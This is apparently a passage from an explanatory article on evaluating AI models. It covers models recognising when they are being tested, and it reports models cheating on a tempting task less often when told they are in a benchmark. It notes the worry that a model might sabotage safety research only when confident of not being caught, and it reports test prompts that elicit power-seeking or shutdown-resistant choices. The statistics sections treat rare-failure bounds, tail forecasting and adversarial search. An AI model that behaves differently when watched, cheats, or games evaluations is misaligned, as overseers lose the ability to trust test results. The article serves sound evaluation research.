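| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

All three rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. The model recognised conventional tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

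The result for simulated conversations may be too favourable, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun, whereas in a real forecast the earlier replies come from an older model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that how real a transcript appears depends partly on which model wrote it. Six models judged one another's transcripts from real use, and all six rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Differences between the writing models accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the ratings. The effect remained even when the judging model could rewrite up to nine of the last messages.

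Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, also compared how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Their measure was the *AUROC*, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The scores also depend on the questions used, and a set chosen for one model can make another appear less aware of tests than it is. Because the models were asked to rate the transcripts, the scores don't measure whether they think about tests unprompted.

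Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate two reasons a model may recognise a test. The environment may look artificial, for example because the tool responses are implausible, or the task may be one that people rarely give to a model. They built a realistic imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran ordinary tasks from their own institute in it. When shown a simulated and a real session side by side, the most accurate of the three models in this comparison identified the simulated one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

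The models could still recognise the scenarios that the institute cared about, in which a model helps with AI safety research and has a chance to sabotage it, and they often cited the high stakes. When allowed to reason first, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The institute found no sabotage by any of the models, but could not rule out that a model would sabotage research only when confident of not being caught.

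A more realistic environment won't remove suspicion that comes from the task itself. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion may not invalidate the test, because a model that suspects a test whenever it meets such a task would also suspect one in real use. In the formulas, a and b would then be equal for that kind of task, and so would the two rates.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models, and the classifiers distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six. Anthropic also examines activations, and cheema (2026) discusses its results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in a LessWrong forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge connected internal signs of awareness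 to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

### Better or worse behaviour in tests

A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models all did worse in a safety test called "Respecting Warnings" than in similar situations from real use of Codex, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they suspect a test. The models' reasoning included statements that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test trials and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

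The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warnings as an attack. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, and trials that led to a wrong guess may have been harder for other reasons. The real cases also show that b is not always close to zero, at least for coding agents.

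An experimenter can measure the effect of awareness more directly by telling a model that it is in a test. In a quick experiment that the author calls very tentative, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The experiment compared two Anthropic models with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

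| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

The line's effect on the cheating rate differed by 23 percentage points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Evaluators who measured the effect on Fable 5.1 and assumed it would stay the same would have expected Fable 5.2 to cheat about 30% of the time with the line, four times the rate peralice observed.

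## What can a limited set of trials say about rare behaviour?

When a behaviour is too rare to appear even in a large sample of conversations, evaluators have to decide what a count of zero means.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 3,000 trials, that chance is 74% if the system fails once in 10,000 uses and 5% if it fails once in 1,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

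(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a series of operations has had no complications. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the bound is 1 in 1,000, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but evaluators would need three million trials with no failures to lower the bound to 1 in a million.

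*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a failure rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. For example, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 97% chance of not appearing in 3,000 trials, so a clean result is likely whether or not the system has the behaviour.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent and graders catch every failure. If the 3,000 clean trials are 100 runs each of 30 prompts, the sample contains only 30 prompts, so the bound on the failure rate for prompts in general is about 10%.

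Published results of 0% are hard to compare for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several developers' reports and found that OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. If a report of 0% omits the number of trials, readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the true rate.

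Above all, the bound holds only if the trials and the later uses come from the same distribution. Three thousand trials of short tasks in which the behaviour never appeared give no bound on its rate in long tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates similar bounds for agents on multi-step tasks, warns that these bounds depend on assumptions about transfer that audits do not test.

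### Measuring how close each query comes to failure

A single clean trial shows only that a query did not cause a failure that time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's reply to it will show the behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment is likely to include more extreme ones. The method has five steps:

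1. Draw m test queries from the same distribution as the n queries expected in deployment.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score there is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting it back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

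The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of draws approximately follows one of three standard forms. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that falls exponentially, so ln S is a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this form for their scores, but it remains an assumption.

If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in 1,000 test queries, the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million for the riskiest 1% of queries and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest 0.1%. The logarithm has halved, so it should halve again with each further step:

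| Share of queries at least this risky | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 0.000001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.14 | 32% |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. For a deployment with 100,000 queries, they work out as follows:

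- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The forecast is 10%.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It is 1 in 100,000 for a threshold of 10%, and about 1 in 5 million for a threshold of 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one bad reply when the model answers each query once, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It is about 44% on average, and roughly four-fifths of the expected bad replies come from the ten or so queries with elicitation probabilities above 1%.

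Running the 1,000 test queries once each would almost certainly have produced no failures. The rule of three would then have given an upper limit of 300 bad replies in 100,000, whereas the line predicts an average of 0.6. The forecast is much more precise because it also assumes a shape for the tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, and had a language model write 100,000 queries per substance. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, so the forecasts covered at most 900 times as many queries as the samples.

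They also used two-option questions to test whether system prompts could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. In this test, each "query" was one of about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants.

The alternative was a *log-normal* forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of the riskiest. The table converts the average errors, which Jones and colleagues give in powers of ten, into factors:

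| Forecast | Error with the fitted tail | Error with the log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 47 times | 235 times |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Misuse, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 19 times | 330 times |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The fitted tail was much more accurate than the log-normal, but a 47-fold error is still large. For the worst-query risk in the misuse tests, the fitted tail's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. When the researchers averaged the misaligned answers over sets of ten questions, the two methods had similar errors.

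The error for aggregate risk grew slowly with the size of the deployment, from a factor of 14 at 10,000 queries to a factor of 23 at 500,000. The log-normal's error grew from a factor of about 200 to about 490. However, the researchers built the larger deployments by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, so those deployments could not contain anything rarer than what was already in that set.

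The error in forecasts of worst-query risk did not grow steadily with the number of deployment queries. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts were off by an average factor of 19 at 10,000 deployment queries, 29 at 70,000 and 16 at 90,000. These averages are noisy, since 100,000 queries provide only one non-overlapping set of 90,000. Adding test queries reduced the error more clearly, from an average factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to 22 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but could not afford to check.

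The line is also sensitive to chance because only ten scores determine it. In the worked example, if the score rose 30% more slowly or more quickly beyond the riskiest 0.1% of queries, the worst-query risk would be 3% or 22%, respectively, instead of 10%. Errors of that size are common with ten scores.

An estimate of rare behaviour can be unreliable even when the statistical model behind it fits the test data well. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how heavy the tail of a model's toxicity scores was before and after adding noise to the model's input. With 2,000 prompts, the noise appeared to change the measure by 0.28, and the fits passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the change was 0.009.

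### Estimating each query's probability

The method needs scores that differ between queries, so it cannot work if every score is zero. In the worked example, the riskiest test query has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 10,000, so evaluators would need about 30,000 replies to that query for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each query and counted any reply that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the risk from the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for forecasts that assumed the risk would stay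 at the highest level seen in the tests.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples with *importance sampling*. They altered a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from this unsafe version and corrected for the change. If P(x) is the original model's probability of writing reply x, P′(x) the unsafe version's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, then

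elicitation probability ≈ average of h(x) · P(x)/P′(x)

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a particular harmful reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial systems.

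The same study shows that checking one reply per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

Angell and colleagues then forecast the worst-query risk for unseen queries, and their forecasts closely matched the results. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and used a random 30% of the 7,725 queries as the test set to predict the rest, the deployment set. Nearly every request therefore had rewordings in both sets, and the deployment set was only about twice as large as the test set. The result supports the probability estimates, but the experiment did not test forecasts for new kinds of request or for a deployment set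 many times larger than the test set.

### Kinds of query missing from the tests

The forecast can fail even when the test queries are a fair random sample. Suppose a share ε of all queries is of an unusually dangerous kind. The probability that m test queries include none of them but n deployment queries include at least one is

(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

If the dangerous kind makes up 1 in 10,000 queries, this probability is 90% for 1,000 test queries and 100,000 deployment queries. The ten highest test scores then come only from ordinary queries, and the line can be far too low. If the kind never occurs in the test population, overlap fails, and drawing more test queries from that population cannot help.

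*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) distinguishes this source of error from random noise and from curvature in the tail. It also proves that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different tails. For example, a new kind of query that makes up 2 in every 100,000 barely changes the overall mix, but it may supply the two riskiest queries in a deployment of 100,000.

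They also tested the forecast on real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, where the behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the forecast from 44 prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size with the worst forecast for each model, the highest actual probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Those factors overstate the usual error, because they come from the worst size for each model, and 44 prompts is fewer than Jones and colleagues used.

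Missing types of query may not be the main cause here. In a related analysis of one model, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the test set were, on average, too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. Multiplying the forecast by a fixed safety factor therefore can't correct it.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its riskiest scores lie closer to the line. A version that changes the model very little reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. An earlier version improved the forecasts but made the models useless, because their replies collapsed into asterisks.

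Evaluators can also estimate the chance that a new session will show a type of failure absent from all earlier ones. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on this chance. Its experiments sample from a fixed collection of 4,961 sessions, so the true chance is known. The bound applies only to further sessions from that collection and does not cover users who bring different work.

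### Users who search for failures

Jones and colleagues assume that people choose their queries without reacting to the model's replies, but someone looking for a harmful answer can repeat a promising query. If its elicitation probability is 1%, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators can allow for repetition if they know how elicitation probabilities vary from query to query. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a standard distribution to the results of a few attempts per query and uses it to predict success after many attempts.

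Rewording is harder to account for, because a user who keeps changing a query until it works is no longer drawing at random from the test distribution. Angell and colleagues estimated an elicitation probability of about 1 in a million for one request to Phi-4, but the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%.

Evaluators can search for queries that cause failures, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to matter in use and miss others that users will find. To estimate the risk from users who search for such queries, evaluators could treat each person's whole series of attempts as one trial. If a hundred people tried and none succeeded, the upper bound on a later user's chance of success would be about 3%, provided that later users search in the same ways and for no longer.
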